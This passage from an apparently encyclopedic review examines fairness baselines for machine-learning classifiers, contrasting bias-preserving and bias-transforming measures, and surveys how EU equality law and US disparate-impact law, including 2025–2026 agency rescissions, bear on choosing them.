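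In the same model, when the lender's costs depend on accuracy, its results can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy and so easier to classify correctly. Valdrighi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that imposing fairness in every round can harm the disadvantaged group, for example through loans that people cannot repay. The theory therefore does not always favour parity, but it does show that today's disparity may partly result from earlier decisions, which weakens the case for treating it as a neutral starting point.

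### European law

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell apply a similar distinction to law in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces every label exactly always satisfies it. Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration are bias preserving. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because a classifier that copies unequal labels fails it.

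By this test the amplification target is bias preserving, since copying the labels gives an amplification of 0. Unlike with equalised odds, any classifier with less disparity than the data also meets the target, whatever its errors.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU equality law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing disadvantage as well as treating people alike. They think organisations should have to justify using a bias-preserving measure in areas with a history of inequality. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality partly fits this reading. It prohibits apparently neutral practices that put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The disadvantage counts even if the organisation's historical data contain the same gap. However, the directive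 does not require parity, because an organisation can lawfully keep a practice that produces a gap if it can justify it.

EU law also limits what an employer can do to equalise results. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave priority to equally qualified women in areas where they were under-represented. A classifier that applied an easier cut-off to one group could be challenged on similar grounds.

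The EU's AI Act does not settle which baseline to use. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues note that it does not specify how to do this.

### American law

American employment law has a test for when a disparity is acceptable. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. Workers must first show that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the workers can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

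The first step compares selection rates, as demographic parity does, and makes no allowance for a gap that was already in the data. The second is close to Yeom and Tschantz's question about the construct, because an employer has to show that its criterion is relevant to the job. *Mind the Gap* (2024) suggests a way to connect this step with amplification. Under certain causal assumptions, it splits a classifier's disparity into the part inherited from the true outcome and the part added by optimisation, and it proposes weaker and stronger forms of business necessity. An employer might be able to justify the inherited part but not the added part.

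The 80% rule is only a guide to the first step of the legal test. Under the 1978 guidelines, smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise popular fairness software for presenting the rule as the whole test. Whether a classifier meets an ε1 target of 0.2231 therefore does not determine whether it is lawful.

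In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order cannot repeal Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact explicitly.

Several agencies have since changed their own rules:

- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
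- The Education Department followed in July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reports that it will no longer treat a school policy as discriminatory for harming one group disproportionately unless the discrimination is intentional.
- The health department issued a final rule on the same subject, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) summarises.
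- The Federal Trade Commission said it would stop bringing such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 on the 1978 guidelines goes further than these changes. According to Knappenberger (2026), *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the department argues that the guidelines work as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" and push employers to make decisions based on race. It would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. The department relies on *Allen v. Milligan*, a Supreme Court decision from a week earlier about electoral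 maps in Alabama. Its opinions do not bind courts, which may or may not extend that decision to employment.

Two other changes affect the data that a fairness baseline needs. In October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Yeom and Tschantz use arrest records as their example of a label that may misrepresent the construct. In July the commission had also proposed to end the annual reports on the race and sex of employees that larger companies have submitted since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Without those reports, outsiders would find it harder to measure disparities in a company's workforce.

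Workers can still bring their own claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants over 40 to proceed together in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which they claim that Workday's screening software had a disparate impact on older people. States also have their own laws, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

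A developer who tries to reduce a disparity also faces legal limits. Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, which rules out the most accurate way of meeting either target in hiring. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a valid test because of a racial gap in performance. Both penalties use group membership to change a classifier, though only during training. The amplification penalty usually changes it less, but it is unclear whether this would matter legally.

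A less risky approach may be to train many classifiers without a penalty and choose the one with the smallest disparity. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that the highest and lowest disparate impact among retrained models often differed by about 20%, while the highest and lowest accuracy usually differed by less than 5%. The main exception was random forest models trained on mortgage records, where choosing the least unequal version might reduce accuracy by about 5%. The chosen model could also serve as the less discriminatory alternative that workers need to identify in court.
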